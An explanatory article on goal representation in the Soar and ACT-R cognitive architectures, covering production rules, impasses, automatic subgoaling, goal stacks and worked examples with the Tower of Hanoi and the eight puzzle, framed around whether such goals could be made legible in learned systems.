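# Goal stacks, impasses and automatic subgoaling in Soar and ACT-R, and whether they show how to make a learned system's goals legible

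## Production systems, subgoals and what makes a goal legible

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, which are computer programs that supply a fixed set of memories and processes for researchers to use in modelling many different tasks. Models of mental arithmetic and driving can run on the same architecture and differ only in the knowledge their authors put in. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar and ACT-R as the two oldest and most widely used architectures. Researchers still work with both, lately alongside large language models, as in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026).

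Soar and ACT-R keep their current goals in working memory, a store of symbols that describes the present situation. A researcher can pause a run, print the store and usually find the goal there. Trained neural networks have no comparably readable store, since their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted and nobody labelled. Could the builders of trained systems make goals readable by copying the older arrangement?

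In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out that a language model which receives a text X and continues it with Y does roughly what an if-then rule does when it rewrites X as XY. They conclude that the control machinery built around such rules might also suit language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to choose and take actions. But they also note that the older systems were limited to domains that logical predicates could describe, and needed a great many rules written in advance. The goals in those systems may have been readable only because people wrote the rules. If so, copying the architecture would not make a language agent's goals readable.

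Soar and ACT-R also differ in where subgoals come from. Soar's architecture creates one automatically when its rules don't determine what to do next, and Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, called this the most novel feature of their design. In ACT-R, a subgoal appears only if a rule creates it. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, gives the example of a child's column addition, where a rule that matches the goal of working on the tens column sets a subgoal that may deal with the carry.

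### Rules and working memory

A production rule is an if-then rule. Its conditions describe a pattern in working memory, and when the pattern is present, the rule can fire and carry out its actions, most of which add to working memory or change it. A production system is a collection of such rules and a fixed procedure for running them. The order of steps depends on which rules match, not on a master program that lists them, and each firing changes which rules match next.

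Laird's introduction to Soar sketches three rules for a program that builds a tower out of toy blocks:

- If a block has nothing on top of it and sits on another block, propose moving it to the table.
- If a proposed move would take away a block that already belongs to the tower, reject the proposal.
- If the program has selected a move, issue the motor command for it.

Suppose block B rests on block C, both in their proper places in the tower, and block A rests on block D off to one side. The proposing rule matches both B and A, so it fires once for each. The rejecting rule then matches the proposal to move B and fires. Soar's fixed decision procedure, which is not itself a rule, selects the remaining proposal, to move A. In Soar, the selected move is called an operator, a candidate step that rules propose, evaluate and carry out. The last rule fires, the arm moves A to the table, and perception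 updates working memory. A no longer sits on another block, so Soar withdraws the proposal to move it and the cycle starts again. Without the rejecting rule, there would have been two candidates and no basis for choosing between them, which is one of the situations that make Soar create a subgoal.

ACT-R runs a stricter cycle. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, sets out the 2004 version in full. In that version, rules match against a small number of buffers, each holding a single item, and one rule fires per cycle of about 50 milliseconds. If several rules match, the one with the highest utility fires. Utility is U = PG − C, where P is the estimated probability of reaching the goal if the rule fires, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost, usually in time. Random noise shifts the utilities slightly from cycle to cycle, so the same model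 can act differently in identical situations.

The goal matters because rules can test it like anything else in working memory. Anderson and colleagues imagine a person who sees the numbers 64 and 36 and might add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone. Nothing on the page determines which. A model needs a stored goal to choose among these actions, and it must keep that goal while it works through the intermediate sums.

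### Problem spaces, and why subgoals suggest a stack

Programs represented goals as data before Soar or ACT-R existed. In 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to solve many kinds of problem in the way people do. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), they took their method from recordings of people thinking aloud while doing logic exercises.

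GPS treated every problem as a search through a problem space. The space consists of states, which are the possible situations, and operators, which turn one state into another. A goal is a desired state, or a test that picks out acceptable states, as checkmate does in chess. GPS generates states one at a time by applying operators, rather than holding the whole space in memory, and its success depends on choosing operators well.

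GPS chose operators by means-ends analysis, which meant computing the differences between the current state and the goal, then picking the operator that would best reduce the most important one. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. GPS picks this operator without checking whether it can be applied yet. Here it can't, because the traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket. GPS therefore treats being able to board the flight as a subproblem and tries to solve it by the same method, which may produce further subproblems.

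A program that sets a goal aside to work on a subgoal has to remember which goal to return to. The obvious way is to use a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first one out. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) describes how this works. The newest goal directs behaviour. If that goal is too big to achieve directly, the program pushes a subgoal on top of it. After achieving the subgoal, the program pops it off, which uncovers the goal underneath. During means-ends analysis, the uncovered goal is always the right one to resume. The paper warns that a stack is sufficient for this but not necessary, because any other store would work if an additional process supplied what the store lacked. The paper is about people, whose memory for an unfinished goal may be much less orderly than a stack.

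GPS had a weakness that pushed Newell towards production rules. Its subroutines didn't check the wider situation, so once one had control it could keep going deeper into a hopeless subproblem. People didn't behave like that. Many of their decisions looked like separate bits of knowledge, each applied whenever the circumstances called for it. An if-then rule is a natural way to write such knowledge. Because all the rules are matched against the same working memory, any of them can respond to a change unrelated to the current subproblem.

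### The Tower of Hanoi

The standard laboratory task for studying subgoals is a puzzle with three pegs, here A, B and C, and a set of disks of different sizes. At the start, all the disks sit on peg A, largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the pile on peg C by moving one disk at a time, taking only the top disk from a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Three disks take at least seven moves. The largest disk can't go to C until the two smaller ones are out of the way on B, which takes three moves. Moving the largest takes one, and bringing the other two across on top of it takes three more. Each extra disk doubles the count and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With disk 1 as the smallest, a solver who uses subgoals would proceed like this:

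| Move | Action | Goals waiting at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disk 1 to C | disk 2 to B; disk 3 to C |
| 2 | disk 2 to B | disk 3 to C |
| 3 | disk 1 to B | disk 3 to C |
| 4 | disk 3 to C | none |
| 5 | disk 1 to A | disk 2 to C |
| 6 | disk 2 to C | none |
| 7 | disk 1 to C | none |

The solver keeps the overall goal of rebuilding the tower throughout, and must make three moves before it can act on the goal of getting disk 3 to C. With four disks the chain is longer. Anderson and colleagues explain that to move disk 4 to C, the solver must first move disk 3 to B, which requires moving disk 2 to C, which in turn requires moving disk 1 to B. The solver therefore sets three subgoals before moving the first disk. The task appeals to psychologists because the number of goals a solver must set up varies from move to move in a known way, so any effort needed to store or recover them should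 show up in response times and errors.

### Two projects with different aims

Soar has existed as experimental software since mid-1982. A 1987 paper on its fourth version traces it back through GPS to the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program of 1956. The aim was a generally intelligent system that could work on the full range of tasks, use whatever problem-solving methods those tasks required and learn about every aspect of them. The paper's examples range from the eight puzzle to a rebuild of about a quarter of R1, an industrial program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Soar is now on version 9, and people have used it to build agents for robots, computer games and large military simulations.

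ACT-R grew out of a theory of human associative memory that John Anderson and Gordon Bower published in 1973. In 1976 Anderson added production rules, an idea borrowed from Newell, to make the first ACT. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, date ACT* to the early 1980s, ACT-R to 1993, and versions 4, 5 and 6 to 1998, 2001 and 2005. Version 7 is version 6.1, renamed after a workshop in 2015. Ritter and colleagues think the architecture is still strongest at modelling memory, because it started there.

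ACT-R was always meant to model people, including how long they take. In Anderson's 1996 account of students reading an equation such as X + 4 + 3 = 13, each of the first three symbols took about 400 milliseconds, which he divided into 300 to scan the symbol and 100 to apply one rule. The next symbol took about 500, and the model accounted for the extra time with a second rule. An ACT-R model that solved the equation faster than any student would therefore be wrong, although a Soar agent that did so would be a success.

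Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that each project's main aim is the other's secondary one, since people have built working agents in ACT-R and models of human behaviour in Soar. Still, the difference in emphasis affects what counts as a good way to store a goal. Perfect recall of every suspended goal is an advantage in an agent, but in a model of a person it is a prediction about human memory that could be false.

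### Four tests of legibility

Sumers and colleagues call production rules "human-legible", in contrast to the parameters of a language model. For goals, being able to read the words is not enough. A program could display a clear sentence about a goal it abandoned an hour ago, or about one that never affected anything it did. A goal structure, meaning the stored goals and the links between them, is legible in a useful sense if it passes four tests:

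1. Can a reader tell from it what the system is pursuing?
2. Is it current, so that the goal on display is the one directing behaviour now?
3. Is it complete, or do other aims shape behaviour without appearing in it?
4. Does editing it change what the system does?

The 1987 Soar paper prints an excerpt from working memory that shows fairly clearly what the system is pursuing. Goal G1 links to a description of the desired arrangement of tiles. Below it, goal G2 links back to G1 and lists three candidate moves, along with the word "tie", which gives the reason G2 exists. But the readable parts depend partly on a programmer's choice of names. According to the Soar manual, the program would run just the same if the blocks in working memory were called "chandeliers". In a trained system, nobody chooses the names. A language agent can write its goals in English, but the English may not be accurate.

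A system has to keep its goal structure current. If someone gives the traveller going to Menlo Park a ticket, the subgoal of buying one should disappear. Soar's designers made the architecture check continuously whether any active goal, at any level, had ended. They noted that AI systems rarely did this because of the computation required.

Completeness is harder, even in hand-written programs. Newell and Simon's textbook example of a production system was a thermostat with four rules that did nothing between 70 and 72 degrees, turned the furnace on below that range and off above it, and called for repairs and switched on an electric heater below 32. No symbol in its working memory stands for the target temperature, so a reader has to infer it from the rules. In the Soar manual's blocks-world program, the goal exists only in a rule that halts the run when the tower is finished, so a printout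 of working memory shows blocks and moves but not their purpose. The manual says that representing goals explicitly has many advantages but is difficult for some goals. ACT-R's goal buffer also doesn't show why one rule fired instead of another. Numerical utilities influence that choice, and Laird's comparison describes a "wall" between numbers of this kind and the data that rules can test.

The editing test shows whether a stored goal causes behaviour or only describes it. Suppose a Tower of Hanoi model has rules that look up the target peg in working memory. If someone changes that entry from C to B before the first move, the rules will match on B and the model will build its tower there. One can predict this by reading the rules' conditions. The thermostat has no such entry, so changing its target means changing its rules. A language model given a written goal in its prompt does have a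 goal that can be edited, but it has no rule conditions from which to predict the effect, so someone has to make the change and watch what the model does.

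## Soar: subgoals created when knowledge runs out

Laird and colleagues designed Soar to create a subgoal when, and only when, its knowledge is not enough to settle a decision. They held that difficulty ultimately comes from not knowing what to do next, so a program whose rules settled every step would never need a subgoal.

Two of the eleven hypotheses about general intelligence at the end of the 1987 paper come from this idea. Universal subgoaling is the hypothesis that any decision can become a problem to work on. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the problem could be which tile to move, how to carry out a chosen move, how good the resulting position is, or how to make an illegal move legal. Automatic subgoaling is the stronger hypothesis that all goals arise from failed decisions and that the architecture generates them all.

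"All goals" is a slight overstatement, because the theory accounts for subgoals but whoever sets up the run supplies the top-level task. The puzzle run printed in the paper starts with a goal, G1, already in working memory, together with descriptions of the starting and desired boards. Laird and colleagues also listed acquiring new tasks automatically among the things Soar could not yet do.

### How Soar detects a lack of knowledge

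Soar checks for missing knowledge at a fixed point in a cycle that it repeats throughout a run. In Laird's introduction to the current version, the cycle has five phases:

1. Input: new data from perception and long-term memory enter working memory.
2. Elaboration: rules draw inferences, propose operators and evaluate them, all in parallel, until no rule has anything left to add or withdraw.
3. Selection: a fixed procedure reads the preferences and either picks one operator or declares an impasse.
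4. Application: rules that test for the selected operator fire and change working memory.
5. Output: commands go out to the motor system and other modules.

In one example, a robot has to pick up an object. During elaboration, one rule marks the object as close enough to pick up if it is within 8 inches. Another proposes moving forward if the robot is lined up with the object, the object is unmarked and nothing is in the way. These additions last only while their conditions hold, so if someone steps in between, Soar withdraws the proposal. Changes made during application stay until a rule removes them, so a program can keep a running count.

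Soar makes a selection only after its rules have stopped firing. By then, every rule that bears on the decision has had its effect, so an impasse means that the rules can't settle the decision directly. The program may still be able to find the answer, for example by trying a move out internally or by retrieving a fact from long-term memory. Soar creates a substate, a new context in working memory, so that the program can look for it. Older papers call this context a subgoal, but Laird now prefers "substate" because any information about a goal is only part of what the context holds.

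Rules influence selection by creating preferences. The Soar manual gives the following kinds:

| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| acceptable | the operator is a candidate |
| reject | the operator is not a candidate |
| better, worse | one operator ranks above or below another |
| best, worst | the operator is as good as any rival, or a last resort |
| indifferent | the choice between this operator and its rivals doesn't matter; an attached number can bias a random pick |
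| require | the program must select this operator to reach the goal |
| prohibit | the program can't reach the goal if it selects this operator |

The 1987 version had all of these except "require", "prohibit" and the numbers.

Soar selects an operator by elimination. It first looks for a required operator, and if there is exactly one and no rule prohibits it, Soar selects it. If there are none, Soar collects the acceptable operators and removes any that a rule has prohibited or rejected. If only one remains, Soar selects it immediately. If several remain, Soar removes any that are worse than another, then keeps only the "best" ones if there are any, then removes the "worst" ones unless no others would remain. If more than one is still left and they are all mutually indifferent, Soar picks one, by default at random. If they are not all mutually indifferent, it declares an impasse. Soar applies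 explicit comparisons before "best" preferences, so if one rule marks A as best and another marks B as better than A, it selects B. The manual notes that this is counter-intuitive.

Soar treats options as indifferent only when its rules mark them that way. *Part V* of the official Soar tutorial, which covers planning, demonstrates this with a puzzle in which the solver has a five-gallon jug and a three-gallon jug and must end up with one gallon in the smaller. In the first version of the program, every rule that proposes a move also marks it as indifferent, and Soar picks moves at random. The tutorial then has the reader delete those markings. On the next run, Soar stops at the first decision and creates a substate. Neither version contains any information about which move is better, but the markings had allowed Soar to choose without it.

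So the procedure detects missing or clashing preferences, which is not quite the same as detecting ignorance. A program with a mistaken rule can select the wrong operator without any impasse. The same can happen when its rules propose only one operator, because Soar selects a lone candidate however bad it is. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues acknowledge in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (1991) that incorrect knowledge can lead to incorrect decisions, and that the program must then recover some other way, such as by backtracking. Someone reading Soar's goals will therefore see the gaps that the selection procedure detected, but not the errors that caused no impasse.

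### The kinds of impasse

In 1987, the selection procedure chose problem spaces and states as well as operators, and any of these choices could fail. Current Soar selects only operators, so the list of impasses has changed:

| 1987 impasse | What is missing | What resolves it | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | a basis for choosing among several candidates | preferences that favour one, eliminate the others or make them all indifferent | operator tie |
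| Conflict | consistency: A ranks above B, and B above A | preferences that require one candidate or eliminate its rivals | operator conflict |
| No-change | any proposal for what to do next | a proposal for a new operator | state no-change |
| No-change | rules that can carry out the selected operator | changes that carry it out, withdraw it or make another operator preferable | operator no-change |
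| Rejection | a candidate that no rule has rejected | a new candidate or, in 1987, a different choice higher up | state no-change |

Laird's introduction lists three types of impasse, counting ties and conflicts as one. The Soar manual separates them and adds constraint failure, which occurs when rules require two different operators, or both require and prohibit the same one. Adding preferences can't resolve a constraint failure, so something has to change that makes Soar withdraw the clashing ones.

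Most impasses in the published examples are ties or operator no-changes. Laird and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had little experience with conflicts and little confidence in their way of handling them.

An operator no-change can occur even when no knowledge is missing. If a robot selects an operator that takes several cycles to finish in the outside world, the operator stays selected during those cycles and Soar declares an impasse. According to Laird, the agent usually just waits. The substate looks like the one Soar would create if the robot had no rules for the action, so someone reading the stack needs to know which operators take time to tell the two cases apart.

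### A tie in the eight puzzle

The eight puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one blank space on a three-by-three board. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. The main example in the 1987 paper uses these two boards:

```
Start      Desired
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

Three moves are possible from the start, each named after the direction in which the tile travels. "Down" moves tile 6, "left" moves tile 5 and "right" moves tile 7. Suppose the program has rules that propose all three as acceptable and rules that can carry them out, but none that compares them. The selection procedure ends up with three candidates and no grounds for choosing, so it declares a tie. Soar creates a new goal, G2, below the original goal G1. Laird (1986), in *Soar User's Manual*, defines the fields that the architecture fills in:

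| Field | Value in G2 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| supergoal | G1 | the goal whose work has stopped |
| impasse | tie | the type of failure |
| choices | multiple | whether any candidates remained |
| role | operator | which choice failed |
| item | O1, O2, O3 | the tied candidates: down, left and right |
| problem space, state, operator | undecided | slots for the work to come |

The record describes the failure in detail, but it contains no method for resolving it. That has to come from rules that match on the record. In this example, they are general rules supplied with Soar, plus one specific to the puzzle that can score a move. The score is 1 if the moved tile arrives in its desired position, 0 if it was out of position before and still is, and −1 if it leaves its desired position. The run then goes as follows:

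1. Rules respond to the tie by suggesting a "selection" problem space, in which the only kind of operator is one that evaluates a candidate. They propose one such operator for each of the three moves and mark them as indifferent, so Soar can start with any of them. It starts with the one for down.
2. No rule can work out the value of down directly. This is an operator no-change, so Soar creates a third goal, G3, below G2.
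3. In G3, rules bring back the original puzzle and starting board and give down a "best" preference. Soar selects down and applies it internally, which puts tile 6 in the bottom row.
4. That is where tile 6 belongs, so down scores 1. A rule then rejects the finished evaluation operator, Soar selects the one for left, and G3 disappears.
5. Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way. Left takes tile 5 out of its correct corner and right takes tile 7 out of its own, so each scores −1.
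6. Rules convert the scores into preferences: down is better than left, down is better than right, and left and right are indifferent.
7. The selection procedure can now choose down for G1. The tie no longer exists, so Soar removes G2. It then applies down to the starting board again, this time as a step in solving the puzzle.

In the paper's trace, Soar reaches the tie in the third decision cycle and doesn't turn to left until the twelfth.

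At its deepest, the stack is quite easy to read. G1 is to solve the puzzle, G2 exists because three moves are tied, and G3 exists because no rule could evaluate the move down. But if Soar treats each new position in the same way, it always takes the move with the highest immediate score, a standard search method called steepest-ascent hill climbing. No goal in the stack mentions hill climbing, and no rule contains it as a procedure. It results from the scoring rule and the way Soar handles ties. With a rule that recognised only the finished board, the same machinery would produce a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it goes before trying another. In a game where an opponent makes every other move, it would produce minimax, the usual method for game-playing programs. Laird and colleagues counted this emergence of methods as a strength and described it as the one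 hypothesis unique to Soar. However, it also means that anyone trying to read the system's intentions has to infer the overall strategy from many small goals.

The paper also shows how adding two rules changes the goals. The first gives a "best" preference to any move that puts a tile in its desired position, and the second gives a "worst" preference to any move that undoes the previous one. With these rules, Soar selects down in the third cycle without creating a subgoal. The first tie comes in the fifth cycle, when the blank is in the centre and no move can put a tile in place. Of the four possible moves, up would undo the last step, so the goal record lists the other three. Laird and colleagues warn that the first rule is only a rule of thumb and will sometimes pick a bad move. When it does, Soar makes the move without an impasse, so the goal record doesn't show that the choice was uncertain.

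### Operators that no rule can carry out

A tie leads to a subgoal of choosing among the tied options. Most people think of a subgoal as part of a larger task, such as picking up a block in order to move it. Soar also creates subgoals of this kind, through operator no-changes.

Laird's introduction gives the example of a robot arm with an operator called move-block. Suppose rules propose move-block and Soar selects it, but no rule can carry it out directly. Soar creates a substate. Rules that recognise this situation propose pick-up there, and Soar selects it. No rule can carry out pick-up either, so Soar creates another substate below, where rules propose simpler operators such as move-above, which positions the gripper over the block. Rules can turn move-above directly into a motor command. At that moment, the states and their operators are:

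| Level | Selected operator | Why there is a level below |
|---|---|---|
| Top state | move-block | no rule carries it out |
| First substate | pick-up | no rule carries it out |
| Second substate | move-above | there is none: rules issue the command |

Once the gripper has closed on the block and lifted it, pick-up is finished and Soar removes its substate. Rules can then propose put-down, which Soar breaks down in the same way. At each step, rules propose whatever suits the situation, and the program doesn't store the breakdown as a plan or a fixed sequence. So if the block slips out of the gripper, rules can propose picking it up again.

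Rosenbloom and colleagues acknowledge that an operator and the substate that carries it out together do the same job as a subgoal that a conventional AI program sets deliberately. The operator specifies the task, and the substate makes it something to work on. Traditional problems of goal management, such as ordering several goals, become problems of choosing operators. This brings Soar closer to systems in which rules set goals. The architecture creates the substate automatically, but the subgoal's content comes from the rule that proposed pick-up, and in most Soar programs a person wrote that rule.

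In one experiment, though, much of the structure came from the architecture. Rosenbloom and colleagues wrote two programs for subtracting numbers column by column. In the first, they laid out the procedure as a hierarchy of operators and problem spaces. In the second, they put nine simple operators into a single problem space with no hierarchy. After the second program had learned which operators to prefer, they gave it 22 − 3. In the units column, it selected the operator that writes down a difference, but that operator could not apply because 2 is smaller than 3, which caused an impasse. In the substate, the program selected the operator that adds 10 to the 2, but it could not apply until the program had borrowed from the tens column, which caused a second impasse. In the new substate, the program moved left and borrowed. Both waiting operators could then apply in turn, and the program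 wrote 9.

This resembles how the General Problem Solver took on a subproblem when it couldn't yet apply an operator it had picked. Rosenbloom and colleagues report that the goals arising during the run formed a hierarchy similar to the one programmed into the first version. The second version's programmers still had to specify when each operator could apply, but they didn't have to specify which goal was part of which.

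The mechanism has also worked on a larger task, configuring computers. Laird and colleagues' rebuilt version of R1, a program that did this, had 34 operators. Rules carried out 26 directly, and the other 8 were complex enough to need their own problem spaces. The links between these operators and spaces looked much like an ordinary diagram of tasks and subtasks.

### What survives a substate, and what ends it

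A program in a substate can create a lot of temporary material, but Soar keeps only the results, which are the items linked to a higher state. In the eight puzzle, G3 contained an imagined board and a score. When G3 ended, Soar deleted the board but kept the score, because the score belonged to an object that already existed in G2. Chunking, Soar's learning method, also uses the results to turn the work done in the substate into a rule, so that the same impasse need not recur.

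This cleanup keeps the stack tidy but can waste effort. In the Soar tutorial's water-jug program, look-ahead may go through many nested ties before it reaches the solution. Finding the solution resolves only the most recent tie, so unless learning is on, the program has to find it again at every level on the way back up.

A substate ends as soon as Soar can make a new decision in a state above it. Soar checks the states from oldest to newest, so a change near the top takes effect before anything below it. Sometimes the substate itself produces the change. For example, while comparing two operators, a program may find a reason to reject the first. If that leaves only one candidate, Soar selects it immediately without finishing the comparison.

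A change outside the agent can also end a substate. Laird describes an agent that is building a tower and has created a substate to decide which of several blocks to move. If a person takes away all the blocks but one, Soar withdraws the proposals for the missing blocks, selects the remaining operator and drops the substate. The substate ends before the agent has worked out which block is best, because it no longer has to choose. The Soar manual calls such an impasse "eliminated" rather than "resolved", and Soar learns no rule from it.

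In Laird and colleagues' design, Soar could check every goal continuously because the architecture had created all of them. It had a record of the failed choice behind each goal, so it only needed to check whether new preferences had changed that choice. If rules could have created goals for arbitrary reasons, someone would have had to supply a separate test for when each goal should end.

### Default rules and bottomless stacks

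If no rule proposes an operator in a substate, Soar reaches another impasse and creates a further substate below it, where rules may again propose nothing. Rosenbloom and colleagues call the outcome a "bottomless pit" of contexts with no content.

The 1987 version of Soar came with 52 default rules to prevent this. There had been 51 in January 1986, according to Laird's manual for that version, and Rosenbloom and colleagues counted 55 in their 1991 paper. Of those 55, 33 set up look-ahead for ties. Another 10 handled operators that could not apply, by searching for a state in which they could. Collectively, the default rules gave each type of impasse a fallback:

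- For a tie, evaluate the candidates. If that fails to separate them, treat them as indifferent.
- For a conflict, evaluate the candidates as well. If that fails, reject them all.
- For an operator no-change, look for a state to which the operator applies. If that fails, reject the operator.
- For a rejection or any other no-change, reject the choice above the one that failed, or halt if there is nothing higher to reject.

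A programmer could override Soar's default rules by proposing a problem space for the specific task. These rules gave their own suggestions a "worst" preference, so any task-specific proposal took priority.

Endless impasses can also arise when a program does have rules to apply. Suppose Soar meets a tie between three moves and the rules propose three operators, one to evaluate each move. If nothing settles which evaluation comes first, Soar meets a second tie, between the evaluations, and then a third. The default rules avoid this by marking the order as unimportant. The Soar tutorial describes another case in the water-jug puzzle. A program that looks ahead can fill a jug, empty it and meet the same tie again one level deeper. The tutorial fixes this with a rule that counts any repeated position as a failure. That rule needs two others to support it, because each substate has a direct link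 only to the state immediately above.

These cases limit the claim that goals come from a lack of knowledge. Missing knowledge produces a substate, but the program needs further knowledge to resolve the impasse. Rosenbloom and colleagues concluded that some of the default knowledge would have to be innate rather than learned, though they couldn't say how much. In current Soar, the rules for resolving ties are in a separate file that programmers can choose to load.

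### What the agent cannot control

According to Laird and colleagues, Soar's architecture defines when a goal terminates, but not whether it succeeded or failed. For example, a substate for carrying out an operator ends if the program produces the intended new state, if a rule rejects the operator because it can't work, or if something higher up makes it irrelevant. In each case, the goal disappears from working memory. Rules also determine whether the task as a whole has succeeded. In the eight puzzle, one rule compares the board with the desired arrangement and marks the state as a success if they match. A person who watches only the goals can tell when the program stopped pursuing one, but has to look at the results to find out whether the program achieved it.

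Perception and action go through the top state. Laird and colleagues listed interaction with an outside environment among Soar's missing features in 1987, and Rosenbloom and colleagues later described the interface as one of the most recent additions. A substate can have its own access to long-term memory, but not to the senses or the motor system. When the robot arm selects move-above two levels down, the rule that carries it out has to place the command in the top state. Laird explains that this lets reasoning in the top state monitor everything that passes between the agent and the world. An outside observer can also find every command there, although the reason for a command may be several levels further down. Some processing bypasses the goals. In the 1991 design, special rules translated between high-level commands and motor signals. These rules could examine only the perceptual and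 motor data, not the goal stack, so that selection didn't have to wait for them in a fast-changing environment.

A Soar agent can't choose to create or delete a goal. In the 1987 version, rules could express preferences about problem spaces, states and operators, but not about goals. Laird and colleagues wrote that goal creation, selection and termination were "not objects of volition for Soar". The current Soar manual describes a similar restriction, under which rules can't create, change or remove the entries that record why a substate exists and which state it came from. Rules can still influence substates indirectly. An "indifferent" preference can prevent a tie, and rejecting an operator ends the substate that was carrying it out. But if working memory shows a tie between three operators, the selection procedure did fail to choose between them. No rule could have put a false explanation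 there, as an agent could if it wrote its own goals.

In his comparison of the two architectures, Laird groups this record with the status reports that modules produce about their own work, such as whether a memory retrieval succeeded. Soar produces such a report when it fails to select or apply an operator. ACT-R has status reports for memory, perception and movement, but none of its buffers holds one for rule selection, so the architecture has no equivalent signal from which to build a subgoal.

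## ACT-R's goal stack: subgoals written into the rules

In the versions of ACT-R released up to 1998, rules created subgoals by pushing them onto a goal stack, so a model had only the subgoals written into its rules.

The best argument for a stack is that it lets researchers study problem solving before they have a theory of memory. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge this advantage even though they want to get rid of the stack. Since the stack reliably supplies the goal to resume, a modeller can concentrate on which subgoals people set and in what order. The stack also yields a prediction about timing. If setting a goal takes time and returning to one takes none, people should pause before the steps that need new goals and take the other steps quickly. Anderson argued that the hierarchy subgoals impose on behaviour is an important part of what distinguishes human cognition from that of other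 species.

### Goals in ACT*

ACT*, the 1983 predecessor of ACT-R, gave goals a special place in memory. Its working memory was the currently active part of a much larger long-term memory. Each item had an activation, a number that rose and fell with use and affected how quickly rules could match the item. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, explain that the current goal was a strong source of activation, which favoured rules that mentioned it in their conditions. They point out that ordinary programs are hard to interrupt, whereas production systems have trouble staying focused because any rule can respond at any moment. The goal's activation helped keep ACT*'s behaviour focused.

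Rules in ACT* built the goal hierarchy by adding goals for the program to achieve later. The architecture then worked through the hierarchy depth-first, popping each subgoal that succeeded and moving on to the next.

Anderson described goals as the only elements in ACT*'s working memory that "sustain activation without rehearsal"; other items faded unless something kept them active. According to Altmann and Trafton, some psychologists then treated this as a finding about people. One study of why people remember intended actions better than other actions relied partly on ACT* to rule out rehearsal as the explanation. But the special status of goals was an assumption built into the program, so it couldn't count as independent evidence.

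### Pushing and popping

*Control in Act-R and Soar* (Johnson, 1997) describes both architectures as they stood at the end of 1996. By then, a goal in ACT-R was an ordinary item in declarative memory, the store of facts, that a rule had pushed onto the stack. ACT-R's developers call any item in this memory a chunk, a term unrelated to chunking in Soar. Each chunk has labelled slots, and a goal's slots typically held the problem's current and desired states.

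ACT-R gave the goal on top of the stack an activation weight of 1 and divided it equally among the items in the goal's slots. If those items were the numbers 6 and 3, each received half, which made it easier to retrieve the fact that 6 + 3 = 9. A rule also had to match the top goal before it could fire.

*Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013) gives six rules for adding numbers column by column. To add 36 and 23, the model starts with the goal of adding two numbers. A rule matches this goal and pushes the subgoal of processing the columns. Another rule matches that subgoal and pushes the subgoal of processing the rightmost column. Since 6 + 3 is less than 10, a third rule writes 9 and pops the subgoal, which puts "process the columns" back on top. The model handles the next column the same way and writes 5. There are no more columns, so one rule pops "process the columns" and another pops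 the original goal.

The stack records which goal to resume, but not how much of that goal is done. Whitehill's model stores the number of the last finished column as a separate fact. When "add two numbers" returns to the top of the stack, the rule that first matched it matches again, so a working version would need an extra condition to stop the model from starting over. When the parent goal needed an answer from the subgoal, the rule that pushed the subgoal could leave a slot of the parent open, and ACT-R filled that slot when it popped the subgoal.

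Subgoals also had a numerical value, which depended on the value of the parent. Rudin and Duek (2015), in *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R*, explain the calculation in the 1998 version. A goal's value, G, is roughly the number of seconds that the model will spend on it. The value of a subgoal is

G′ = rG − b

where r is the probability of reaching the parent goal once the subgoal has succeeded, and b is the time that the rest of the work should take. In one example, a model doing algebra has a goal worth 18 seconds and considers a subgoal of multiplying out a bracket. If r is 2/3 and b is 3 seconds, the subgoal is worth 2/3 × 18 − 3 = 9. With the same odds and cost at each level, a subgoal of that subgoal would be worth 3, and the next one down would be worth −1. No rule that pushed this last subgoal could have a positive expected gain. ACT-R therefore tends to abandon deeply nested subgoals,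 while Soar needs extra rules to avoid a bottomless stack.

### The stack in the three-disk Tower of Hanoi

Four rules are enough to move the tower from peg A to peg C:

- If the goal is to rebuild the tower on a peg and some disks are not yet in place, push the goal of moving the largest of them there.
- If the goal is to move a disk and smaller disks are in the way, push the goal of moving the largest of those to the remaining peg.
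- If the goal is to move a disk and nothing is in the way, move it and pop the goal.
- If the goal is to rebuild the tower and every disk is in place, pop the goal.

The first rule pushes "disk 3 to C". Disks 1 and 2 block that move, so the second rule pushes "disk 2 to B". Disk 1 blocks that move, so the same rule pushes "disk 1 to C". Nothing blocks disk 1, so the model moves it and pops its goal. The table shows the stack just before each move, with the newest goal first. It leaves out the goal of rebuilding the tower, which stays at the bottom of the stack.

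| Move | New goals | Stack before the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | disk 1 to C; disk 2 to B; disk 3 to C |
| 2 | 0 | disk 2 to B; disk 3 to C |
| 3 | 1 | disk 1 to B; disk 3 to C |
| 4 | 0 | disk 3 to C |
| 5 | 2 | disk 1 to A; disk 2 to C |
| 6 | 0 | disk 2 to C |
| 7 | 1 | disk 1 to C |

After move 2, "disk 3 to C" is back on top of the goal stack, but disk 1 is on C, so the model needs one new goal to move it. After move 4, only the overall goal remains. Disk 2 has to go to C next, but disk 1 is on top of it, so the model needs two new goals. Move 7 needs one new goal, for disk 1.

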